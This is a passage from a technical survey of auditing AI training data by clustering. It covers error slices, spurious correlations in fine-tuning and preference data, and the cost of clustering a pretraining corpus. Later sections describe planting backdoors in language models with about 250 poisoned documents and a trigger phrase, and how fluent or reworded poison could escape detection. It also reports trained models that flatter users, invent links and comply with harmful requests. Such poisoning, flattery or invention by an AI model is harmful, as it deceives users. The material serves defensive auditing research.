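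On AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, the model made 475 errors on 7,600 test items. Nine slices, with 452 items in total, contained more than nine-tenths of these errors. One slice held 45 business stories that the model had classified as "world", perhaps because they named countries. Another held 139 items, mostly labeled "science and technology", that the model had classified as "business". These included reports on Intel's profits, so the labels may have been wrong. A slice of errors can therefore indicate either a shortcut or wrong labels, and an auditor has to read the examples to tell which.

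The researchers also planted a shortcut in hand x-rays that a model had to sort into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one group and left the test images unchanged. In all three cases, the worst slice consisted of test images from that group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the planted mark. Because every training image of the group carried the mark, the 80% figure doesn't show whether these images were opponents because of the mark or because of something else about the group. But training images of a group normally help a model recognise that group, so when they hinder it, the auditor has good reason to look at what else they share.

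The method can only find kinds of error that occur in the held-out data, so it would have missed the fault if the test x-rays had carried the same mark. It also returns examples without identifying the feature responsible, so a person has to infer it.

### What people conclude from a slice

Benchmarks with planted faults can't show whether a person who looks at a slice will draw the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students, all of whom had taken a graduate course or worked in machine learning or a related field. The model was a small network that detects objects in everyday photographs, with no planted errors.

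They chose five objects (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli) and took four slices per object from Domino and four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they drew random samples of the photographs in which the model missed the object. This made 60 slices. Each participant worked on 12, four from each method, without knowing which method produced them.

For each object, participants first saw 40 random photographs and the model's overall accuracy. For each slice, they then saw 20 photographs with the errors marked in red. They described a group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

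To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photographs of the object by how well they matched the text. They went through the ranking by hand, collected up to 40 true matches, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matches. For example, if the model recognized 70% of trains in typical photographs, "trains at night" would count as correct only if the model recognized fewer than 50% of trains at night. The researchers left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matches.

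| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Standard error (points) | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino beat the random errors by a statistically significant margin. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's, and as many photographs matched the descriptions, but about half of the descriptions were wrong.

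For the two slice discovery methods, how well a description fitted the slice was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. The rank correlation between the number of photographs that fitted the description and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

The way these methods select photographs can explain this. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of trains at night, and the model finds the train in 70% of them, the same rate as in daytime photographs. A method that searches for errors can return 20 of the 60 failures. All 20 fit the description "trains at night", which wrongly suggests that the model does worse at night, because the method leaves out the 140 successes.

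Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

The study's 136 usable descriptions came from only 15 people and one model, so they are weaker evidence than 136 independent trials would be. The participants were students, and a radiologist looking at x-rays might do better. But the study tested correctness the right way, and an auditor can do the same by collecting new examples that fit a description, including ones the model got right.

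### Starting from named attributes

Later tools reverse the order by naming the attributes first and then looking for combinations on which the model fails. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue that clustering first gives incoherent groups because embedding spaces mix many attributes together, and they cite the human evaluation in support. That study supports them only in part. Its participants found the slices more coherent than random errors, but coherent slices still led to wrong conclusions.

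*HiBug2* uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, such as pose, surroundings and lighting. The model also lists possible values for each attribute and assigns one to every image. A program then searches the combinations. With 20 attributes of five values each, there are 142,500 combinations of three. To avoid checking them all, the program ignores groups of fewer than ten images. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so if only eight images show snow, the program can skip every combination that includes snow. Chen, Zhao and Xu report that their search ran 510 times as fast as a naive one and found about 500 error slices for CLIP.

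Each slice comes with a description, which removes the guesswork that misled the participants. But searching so many combinations produces false alarms. If a model is right on 80% of all images, a group of ten has about a 3% chance of containing five or fewer correct answers by luck. Among 10,000 such groups, about 330 would be false alarms, so small slices should be checked on a second sample. The method also can't find a shortcut that nobody thinks to name. For example, if the proposed attributes were only "lighting" and "pose", it would miss a shortcut based on a photographer's tag.

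*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags text about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, turns the suspicion into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every comment. The developer can then compare the filter's error rates on the matching comments and on the rest. An auditor could use clusters to form suspicions and a tool like SemSlicer to collect examples for testing them.

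### "I hope it is correct"

Language models are harder to audit because their training data often have no classes to split. A spurious correlation may instead link a feature of the prompt to a feature of the response. In an audit first released in December 2025, Jiang and colleagues looked for such links in the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B into Tulu-3, an assistant model with public training data. They recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were present in the prompts and responses of 10,000 examples and, rather than clustering the examples, searched for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often.

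Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p(i) is the share of examples with feature i and p(i, j) the share with both. It is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. If one feature is in 20% of the examples and another in 2%, always alongside the first, the value is 0.41.

Most high values are uninteresting because they link concepts that naturally go together, such as "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common. Many false leads remain. An earlier post on the same work, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, puts the number of possible pairs at about two billion and notes that a single word may activate both features or that a feature may have a poor description. A person has to read the examples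 behind each pair.

To test their method, Jiang and colleagues mixed ten texts with a planted pattern, such as Croatian full of emojis, into ordinary texts to make a collection of 1,000. Their method found the planted patterns. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. Their method failed with a smaller autoencoder of about 16,000 features, probably because the autoencoder often had no feature for what they had planted, such as Croatian.

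In the Tulu-3 data, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response. The examples showed that this was because many answers to mathematical problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language model used for comparison missed this pattern.

To find out whether Tulu-3 had learned this pattern from the data, the researchers listed five features of the prompts that might trigger the sentence, then wrote new prompts that varied them. The new prompts had one part or several, included a character or not, and were about mathematics or programming. Tulu-3 produced the sentence mainly for problems with several parts and a character, including some programming problems. Problems with a single part and no character triggered it less often. The model had therefore learned to associate the sentence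 with the form of a problem as well as its subject.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different assistant built on the same base model, never produced the sentence. The two assistants differ in more than the suspect examples, but the sentence is so specific that it is hard to imagine it coming from anything else. The researchers traced it to a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the answers, and could not tell whether Tulu-3's developers wanted it to carry over. They did not test for harm. The sentence is harmless in itself, but a user could take it as a sign of doubt when it depends on how the question is laid out.

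### Audits of preference data in 2026

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of a dataset before training on it. They studied Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair has a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training makes a model more likely to respond in the chosen way.

The researchers first grouped features that tend to be active together into broader concepts, such as refusing a request. They then clustered the pairs by the concepts present in either response, ignoring which response was the chosen one. Otherwise the clusters would have reflected the very difference that the next step measures. For each pair and each concept R, they computed

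u = (1/|R|) Σ [1(c_g > τ) − 1(r_g > τ)],

where the sum runs over the features g in R. Here c_g and r_g measure how often feature g is active in the chosen and the rejected response, τ is a small threshold, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The effect is the average u inside a cluster minus the average outside it.

Suppose a cluster contains requests for crime stories, and each refusal feature is active in 10% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones. The average u is −0.5. If the average in the rest of the data is 0.05, the effect is −0.55, which predicts that the trained model will refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the outside average removes general differences between chosen and rejected responses, such as chosen responses being longer and activating more features. A second version of the method starts from clusters of prompts instead.

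To see whether a model would learn these patterns, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after. Predictions from clusters of responses matched the observed changes closely, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). For clusters of prompts, R² was 0.58, partly because many of these clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the experiment didn't measure how far the changes carry over to other prompts.

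Many chosen responses complied with harmful requests that the rejected ones had refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by the company behind the audit, notes that these requests were often framed as fiction. On standard safety tests, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all complied with harmful requests more often after preference training. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement.

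Keeping the data and changing the reward gave more consistent results than removing the flagged examples and retraining, though removal would be the most direct way to show that those examples caused the harm. The new reward is r − λs, where r is the original reward for a response, s measures how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Of the methods the researchers tried, only this one fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

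The clusters of prompts exposed narrower faults. After training, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery barely changed. It also gave more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of them were invented. In a third cluster, the training data rewarded a genre of fan fiction in which fish die from a character's flatulence. The researchers tried to prevent four such behaviours. All four became less common on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

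Deleting a cluster may not be enough, as the fan fiction case shows. After the researchers filtered out the matching examples, training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a much larger cluster of the same kind in the data from an earlier training stage. An auditor who finds a bad cluster should therefore search the data from every stage before concluding that such examples are gone.

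Goodfire also cites a test in which researchers planted references to goblins in 5% of the data, which led a model to mention goblins in about half of its responses. Goodfire, which sells a tool based on this research, says its method found and removed the pattern. But according to the paper, the researchers gave the method separate examples of the trait, so the test is stronger evidence that the method can remove a pattern than that it can discover one.

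*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors, gives a clearer example of a data error causing a behaviour. Some of its models invented messages from the user. The researchers traced this to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses with invented messages fell in the worst case from 66.3% to 0.6%. A language model had noticed the behaviour in transcripts, so this case did not involve clustering.

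Language models can also audit the data by reading it. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any harmful patterns and how common they are. For one set of business advice, it reported that 80% to 90% of responses urged people to trust their instincts over evidence. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives an auditor model a similar task. It scores the auditor's predictions against the hidden behaviour the data instilled, using the fine-tuned model's responses as evidence.

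Reading a random sample works well for finding patterns that run through most of the data, but it can miss rare ones. If a pattern appears in 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 200 examples has only an 18% chance of including even one instance, and a single instance seldom looks like a pattern. Clustering the data first would let an auditor sample from every group, including the small ones.

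## Clustering a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model with 70 billion parameters, describes training data that include about 6.4 billion web documents. At this scale, an auditor has to skip most of the comparisons that a small audit would make. Faults can also be far rarer, since a poisoner who supplies a tenth of a small dataset might supply less than a millionth of a pretraining corpus.

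### The cost of a billion documents

Storing one vector of 768 numbers for each of a billion documents takes about 1.5 terabytes at half precision (two bytes per number). Reducing each vector to 64 numbers with PCA, as Sam and colleagues did, would cut this to 128 gigabytes. Keeping a separate 768-number vector for every token would take about 1.1 petabytes if documents average 700 tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose a pooling method before extracting the vectors, or run the model again to change it later.

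A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If k-means first splits them into 50,000 equal clusters of 20,000, the number of pairs within clusters is

50,000 × 20,000² / 2 = 10¹³.

But each pass of k-means compares every document with every centre, which takes 5 × 10¹³ comparisons. Twenty passes would take 100 times as many as the search within clusters.

The times below are calculated for a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, a conservative figure for a current AI chip. They exclude the time needed to move the data, which can be considerable.

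| Step | Comparisons | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 89 days |
| All pairs within 50,000 clusters | 10¹³ | 3 minutes |
| One k-means pass, 50,000 clusters | 5 × 10¹³ | 13 minutes |
| One k-means pass, 10 million clusters | 10¹⁶ | 43 hours |

Producing the vectors usually takes more compute than clustering them. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. An embedding model with 140 million parameters would need about 23 days on the same processor, and a model with 7 billion parameters would need more than three years. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running, so extracting a model's own representations of its entire training corpus takes about a third of the compute used to train it. This is a serious obstacle to finding backdoors, because an independent embedding model may not respond to the trigger.

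### Sampling, approximate search and many machines

The auditor can save computation by running k-means on a random sample and then assigning every other document to its nearest centre. With a 1% sample, only the final assignment takes the full 5 × 10¹³ comparisons. The large clusters should hardly change, but a group of 250 documents would contribute only two or three to the sample, too few to get a centre of their own. PCA fitted on a sample can also miss small groups. Sam and colleagues fitted theirs on about 500,000 examples. If 250 of a billion documents were faulty, a random sample of that size would have only a 12% chance of including any of them.

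More careful sampling can preserve averages closely, but a rare fault hardly affects an average. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* proves that k + 1/ε² examples, chosen using k-means, can reproduce the average loss of a whole dataset to within a factor of 1 ± ε, plus an error that grows with the k-means objective. For ε = 0.01, that is k + 10,000 examples. The proof assumes that the loss changes gradually between neighbouring vectors. If 250 documents in a billion each have a loss 10 units above the rest, they raise the average by 0.0000025.

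Approximate nearest-neighbour search finds the documents closest to a given one without checking every document. One common version compares the given document with the 50,000 cluster centres and then only with the members of the ten nearest clusters. That takes 250,000 comparisons instead of a billion, but it can miss neighbours in other clusters. The search works well when the auditor has one bad document and wants to find others like it. Running it for every document would take as many comparisons as five passes of k-means.

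K-means is also easy to spread over many machines. Each machine holds part of the vectors and a copy of all the centres. It assigns its documents to the nearest centres, then sends back the sum and count of the vectors in each cluster. Each new centre is the total of the sums for its cluster divided by the total count. With 50,000 centres, each machine sends about 150 megabytes per pass, and the documents' vectors don't have to be moved.

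### Hierarchical k-means

Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, ran distributed k-means on 743 million web images. They wanted a balanced training set, in which common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. Plain k-means is poorly suited to this because it splits common subjects across many clusters. About 300 of the 10,000 clusters they made with it showed websites.

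As in the earlier example of the dog pictures, k-means prefers cutting a large group to separating a small one. They express this tendency as a formula. If p is the density of the data in d dimensions, the density of the centres is roughly proportional to

p^(d/(d+2)).

In 768 dimensions the exponent is 0.997, so a region with 1,000 times as many documents gets about 980 times as many centres.

Vo and colleagues reduce this imbalance by clustering repeatedly. The first round of k-means groups the images into 10 million clusters. Three more rounds each group the centres from the round before, making 500,000, then 50,000, then 10,000 clusters. In each of the last three rounds, they also repeat a resampling step ten times. They take a few points near each centre, run k-means on only those points, and reassign all the points to the new centres. Each cluster contributes about the same number of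 points, so large groups have much less influence on the new centres.

To draw a balanced set of N examples from clusters of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, they look for the number n that brings

Σ min(n, sⱼ)

closest to N. For clusters of 1,000, 100 and 10 images and a target of 150, n is 70, and the smallest cluster is kept whole. They start at the top level and repeat the calculation down the tree.

The results depend on how the starting centres are chosen and which model produces the vectors. Training on the balanced images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, from 46.9% to 66.4% when the centres were chosen with k-means++, which picks centres that tend to lie far apart. With randomly chosen centres, accuracy was only 47.7%. When the vectors came from a model trained on the unbalanced images, accuracy fell to 39.6%, lower than with no balancing.

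Vo and colleagues call the first level computationally heavy but give no running times. One pass at that level takes 7.4 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, about 150 times as many as a pass that sorts a billion documents into 50,000 clusters.

Other researchers have since used the method on smaller collections. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) groups 3.2 million images of ice crystals into 50,000, 5,000, 1,000 and finally 200 clusters. *MarineSet* (2026) groups underwater sound recordings at four levels, from 6,000 clusters down to 10. Both use the clusters to balance training data rather than to look for faults.

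### Reciprocal agglomerative clustering

Ordinary agglomerative clustering merges one pair of clusters at a time, which is far too slow for a corpus. In each round, reciprocal agglomerative clustering merges every pair of clusters that are each other's nearest neighbour. With points at 0, 1, 5, 7 and 20, the first round merges 0 with 1 and 5 with 7. The point at 20 stays unmerged because its nearest neighbour is 7, whose own nearest neighbour is 5. If no two members of a cluster may lie more than 5 apart, merging stops after this round.

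Sam and colleagues used this algorithm to form their 170 million clusters. It builds larger clusters out of smaller ones, so it suited their search over many distance limits. A distance limit also works better for finding rare faults than a fixed number of clusters does, because a tight group of 20 documents can keep its own cluster however many documents surround it. But nobody can read through 170 million clusters, so the auditor needs a way to rank them.

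### What the clusters capture

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares k-means clusters with categories that people can name. Its system, WebOrganizer, sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or sports, and separately into 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or user review. A large language model labeled sample pages, and the researchers trained small classifiers to reproduce its labeling across a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They then computed a vector for each document with an embedding model and used k-means to split the same corpus into 24 clusters.

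They measured the match with normalized mutual information. The entropy of the topics,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

measures how uncertain the topic of a random page is. The mutual information I(C;T) is the amount by which knowing the page's cluster reduces that uncertainty. The normalized version is

NMI(C;T) = 2 I(C;T) / (H(C) + H(T)).

It is 0 if the clusters reveal nothing about the topics and 1 if each determines the other.

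The clusters scored about 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format. If there were only two topics and two clusters, all of equal size, a score of 0.46 would mean that about 12% of the pages were in the wrong cluster, and a score of 0.13 would mean that about 29% were. Random assignment would put 50% in the wrong cluster. Topic and format scored 0.10 against each other, so some of the clusters' slight match with format may come from topic.

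Using 576 clusters instead of 24 changed the scores by no more than 0.03, but the measure penalizes finer clusters. If all clusters and topics were equal in size, 576 pure clusters would score only 0.67, because H(C) would be twice as large as with 24. An unchanged format score of 0.13 would then mean that a page's cluster provides about 0.9 of the 4.6 bits needed to identify its format, up from 0.6 with 24 clusters. Finer clusters probably capture more about format, but they still miss most of it.

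This matters for an audit because several faults of web text involve format. WebOrganizer's formats include "Spam / Ads", which covers pages stuffed with search keywords, and "Truncated", which covers pages cut off by a paywall or a login. Clusters that follow topic will tend to group a truncated health page with other health pages. An auditor who knows which format to look for can train a classifier instead. On pages where the large model was confident, Wettig and colleagues' format classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement.

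*K2-V2* also contains a topic map of its web documents. The researchers used BERTopic, a tool that typically reduces document vectors with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN and lists the characteristic words of each cluster. They formed 128 groups from a subset of the data and merged them by hand into 17 topics. An average topic covers about 376 million of the 6.4 billion documents, so the map is useful for describing the corpus but far too coarse to expose a rare fault.

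The same report's analysis of near-duplicates, which used MinHash rather than representations, is more useful to an auditor. Small clusters were often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents mostly contained templates, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

### Better selection and found faults

Most evidence for clustering at this scale concerns data selection. Vo and colleagues clustered 789 million web documents, drew a balanced set of 200 million, and trained 7-billion-parameter language models on each version. Balancing raised accuracy on a test of science questions from 35.5% to 40.1%. On a second collection, already filtered for similarity to Wikipedia, it raised accuracy from 37.6% to 40.8%.

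Wettig and colleagues changed how much of the training data came from each of their 24 clusters. They chose the proportions by training 512 small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on two standard tests. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each of several mixtures and averaged each model's scores over nine tasks.

| What the researchers reweighted | Average score |
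|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.6 |
| K-means clusters | 53.2 |
| Formats | 53.4 |
| Topics | 53.7 |
| Topics and formats together | 54.6 |

These gains don't show that the clusters found anything wrong with the data, because a model can also improve when more of its training data resembles the tests. Wettig and colleagues showed this with FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores individual pages for educational value. They copied the filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category, and this alone gave 84% of the filter's improvement in average score. They also note that their categories don't capture misspellings or factual errors, which scores for individual pages might capture better.

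Balancing can also remove good data. Of the 50 largest image clusters in Vo and colleagues' collection, nine showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. These nine held more than 35 million images, and the balanced set kept about 600,000 of them. Models trained on the balanced set did slightly worse at outlining objects and estimating depth, probably because the tests contained many such scenes.

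Most of the direct evidence that corpus-scale clustering finds faults concerns copies. SemDeDup found huge groups of repeated images, and *CuraWeb* (Li et al.) found templated clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages. These faults are the easiest kind to find because they form large, dense clusters.

### How 250 poisoned documents disappear

Planting a backdoor in a language model can take very few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and three runs per setting. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the others,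 all from the two smallest sizes, on half or double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

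The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and for the smallest, 0.0035%. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

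Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a summary of the study, Anthropic also says that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

If the number of poisoned documents stays constant as corpora grow, they become harder to find by clustering. The table shows how diluted 250 poisoned documents among a billion would be, even if they all fell into one cluster of average size.

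| Clusters | Average cluster size | Poisoned share | Time to inspect every cluster for one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 42 million | 0.0006% | 24 minutes |
| 576 | 1.7 million | 0.014% | 10 hours |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 1.25% | 21 working weeks |
| 10 million | 100 | Enough to fill two clusters | 83 working years |

With 50,000 clusters, someone who reads five random documents from the cluster containing the poisoned ones has a 6% chance of seeing a poisoned document. Reading 100 raises the chance to 72%, but reading 100 from every cluster means reading 5 million documents. A language model could do this, although a single odd page among 100 web pages would rarely look like an attack.

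The poisoned documents may also land in different clusters. If 250 documents were spread at random over 50,000 equal clusters, there would be about a 54% chance that no two shared a cluster. The documents in the study would probably be easier to find because they were largely gibberish, which an ordinary filter for garbled text might remove. Fluent documents on 250 different topics would be much harder to find, since document clusters mainly follow topic.

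False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a corpus of about a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. It would flag about 10 million documents, of which 225, or about one in 44,000, would be poisoned. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 4.4 million.

Selecting data by cluster could keep more poisoned documents than random selection would. If an auditor kept a random 200 million of 789 million documents, about 63 of 250 poisoned ones would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model in the experiments. Balanced sampling keeps small branches of the cluster tree whole, so all 250 would remain if they lay in such a branch. If they lay in a crowded branch, balanced sampling would remove more of them than random selection would.

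### Clustering again within clusters

An auditor can make a rare group more visible by clustering each cluster again. The auditor takes the 20,000 documents in one cluster, fits a new PCA to them alone, and splits them into perhaps 100 smaller clusters. Differences between topics no longer dominate the variance, so the new axes can describe finer differences. The second round adds little computation. Across the whole corpus, one pass of k-means takes 10¹¹ comparisons, a five-hundredth of the number in a first-round pass.

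By the earlier rule of thumb for k = 2, k-means would need 250 faulty documents to lie about 1,600 standard deviations away from the rest to isolate them in a corpus of a billion. If the same 250 were in a cluster of 20,000, they would need to be only about 7 standard deviations away.

However, the second round can't reunite documents that the first separated. To look for a fault that occurs across topics, the auditor could subtract each cluster's centre from its members' vectors and cluster the resulting vectors from the whole corpus together. Truncated pages about health and truncated pages about sports might then group together. SCAn similarly assumes that examples vary in the same way within every class, but web topics may differ too much for that to hold.

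The auditor can also narrow the search before clustering. Suppose the auditor computes each document's loss under a small language model and keeps the 0.1% with the highest loss. That leaves a million documents, which k-means can split into 5,000 clusters of 200. A person could review the clusters in about 83 hours, at a minute per cluster. The remaining documents should include gibberish, and 250 examples would be enough to fill a cluster. The loss filter would discard fluent poisoned text, because its loss is ordinary.

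### Long documents with one bad passage

Mean pooling dilutes a bad passage just as it dilutes a short trigger. In a 5,000-token page, 50 bad tokens get only 1% of the weight. Some embedding models also cut off the end of a long text. The one Wettig and colleagues used accepts at most 8,192 tokens, which is enough for most web pages but not for a book.

Splitting documents into passages reduces the dilution, because the same 50 bad tokens get 20% of the weight in a passage of 250 tokens. A billion web documents of average length would yield about 3 billion passages, and their vectors would fill about 4.6 terabytes. The books in the K2-V2 data average 69,000 words, so each would yield about 370 passages. Overlapping the passages, so that bad text split between two of them appears whole in another, roughly doubles the number.

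Each passage has to come from a single document. Sam and colleagues followed the common pretraining practice of packing texts together, in their case into sequences of 1,280 tokens, so a single vector could represent parts of several documents. An auditor who flagged such a sequence would still have to find which document caused the problem.

Clustering passages instead of whole documents can also group faults that would otherwise be scattered across clusters. If an attacker inserts the same paragraph into 250 pages on different topics, the vectors of the pages will lie far apart, but those of the paragraphs will be nearly identical. The auditor can then remove the paragraph and keep the rest of each page. An attacker could avoid this by rewording the paragraph each time. An attacker also may not need many pages, because, as Anthropic points out, someone who can get one poisoned page into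 the training data can make that page longer.

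## Checking a suspicious cluster and deciding what to do

Even when a detector works well, most of the examples it flags can be sound. Suppose 1,000 of a million training examples are faulty (0.1%), and an audit has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 of the faulty examples and 9,990 of the 999,000 sound ones, so its precision is

950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%.

About eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. A second test with the same error rates would raise the precision to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two tests on the same vectors tend to make the same errors, so the auditor needs different kinds of evidence.

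| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pipeline on clean data | False alarms are rare on such data | Whether the suspect data are similar enough |
| Repeat with other seeds, layers and k | The cluster doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting | Whether it is a fault or a natural group |
| Measure separation in the original vectors | Dimensionality reduction didn't create the cluster | Whether it is a fault or a natural group |
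| Plant known faults | The pipeline finds faults of that kind | Whether real faults are as easy to find |
| Review blind | The cluster has more visible faults than random examples do | Faults that people can't see |
| Retrain without the cluster | The examples affect the model | Whether they are faulty, since sound examples also affect it |

### Clean data as a control

Control runs on clean data measure how often the pipeline raises false alarms. Activation Clustering raised false alarms in two of Tamang's five clean CIFAR-10 runs, flagging about 3% of the images each time. On clean chest X-rays, it flagged nothing in any of five runs. Tamang doesn't know why two CIFAR-10 runs differed from the rest. Some trained models may happen to separate near-duplicates or visual subtypes within a class, with the smaller group falling below the 35% limit.

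A single control run can therefore mislead. If 40% of runs on clean data raise false alarms, one control run misses the problem 60% of the time, and three runs all miss it 22% of the time. Even five runs give only a rough estimate, because two alarms in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%.

The clean data should resemble the suspect data in size, classes and sources, and should go through every step, including training a model. Verified sets are usually small, so it is fairer to compare them with a random sample of the same size from the suspect data. Data that people only believe to be clean may contain unnoticed faults, which would make a real alarm look normal.

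### Does the cluster come back?

The adjusted Rand index measures how well two clusterings of the same examples agree. Let A be the number of pairs of examples that share a cluster in the first run, B the number in the second, M the number that share a cluster in both, and N the number of all pairs. Random clusterings with the same cluster sizes would have about AB/N such pairs in common. The index is

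(M − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when two clusterings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. Suppose one run splits six traffic signs into {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, and another splits them into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. The first run puts 7 pairs of signs in the same cluster, the second puts 6, and 4 pairs are together in both. With 15 possible pairs, chance would give an overlap of 7 × 6/15, or 2.8. The index subtracts this from both the actual overlap and the average of 7 and 6, then divides the first result by the second, giving (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

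*One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes doctors' notes, shows how much clusters can change with the random seed and other settings. It grouped its findings with UMAP and a density-based method. Three UMAP seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, and an index comparing each pair of runs was between 0.67 and 0.81. Across 24 combinations of other settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54, and a group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed whole in only one combination.

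Repeating only the clustering step understates how much the clusters can vary. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) fitted Gaussian mixtures to representations of neurons from the visual cortex of mice. The results depended more on the random start as the number of clusters grew, and they agreed even less when the representations came from separately trained models. An auditor with enough compute should therefore retrain the suspect model with a few different seeds.

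The index can stay high even when a small cluster disappears. In the earlier class of 490 indoor dogs, 490 outdoor dogs and 20 faulty pictures, suppose one run finds all three groups and another puts the faulty pictures with the indoor dogs. The index is still 0.96. Jaccard similarity reveals the change, because comparing the original cluster of 20 with the merged cluster of 510 gives 20/510, or 0.04.

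*Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) uses this measure to look for rare types among 146 kidney tumours. The silhouette score was highest with two clusters, of 69 and 77 tumours, which would have hidden any rare type. The researchers ran k-means 20 times for each k from 2 to 10, scored every cluster separately, and chose k = 5.

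An auditor can also cluster random samples of the data. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of theme park visitors, clustered 1,000 random samples, each containing 80% of its data. For each pair of visitors, it computed how often the two shared a cluster when both were in the sample. An auditor can average this share over pairs inside the suspicious cluster and compare it with the average for pairs with only one member in it.

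A real fault may not appear at every setting, because the wrong layer or k can hide it. A cluster can also be stable without indicating a fault, as the indoor and outdoor dogs would be. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) clustered short texts using different seeds, 80% of the data or 80% of the dimensions, and found agreement so steady that it didn't rule out any value of k.

### Measuring separation without circular reasoning

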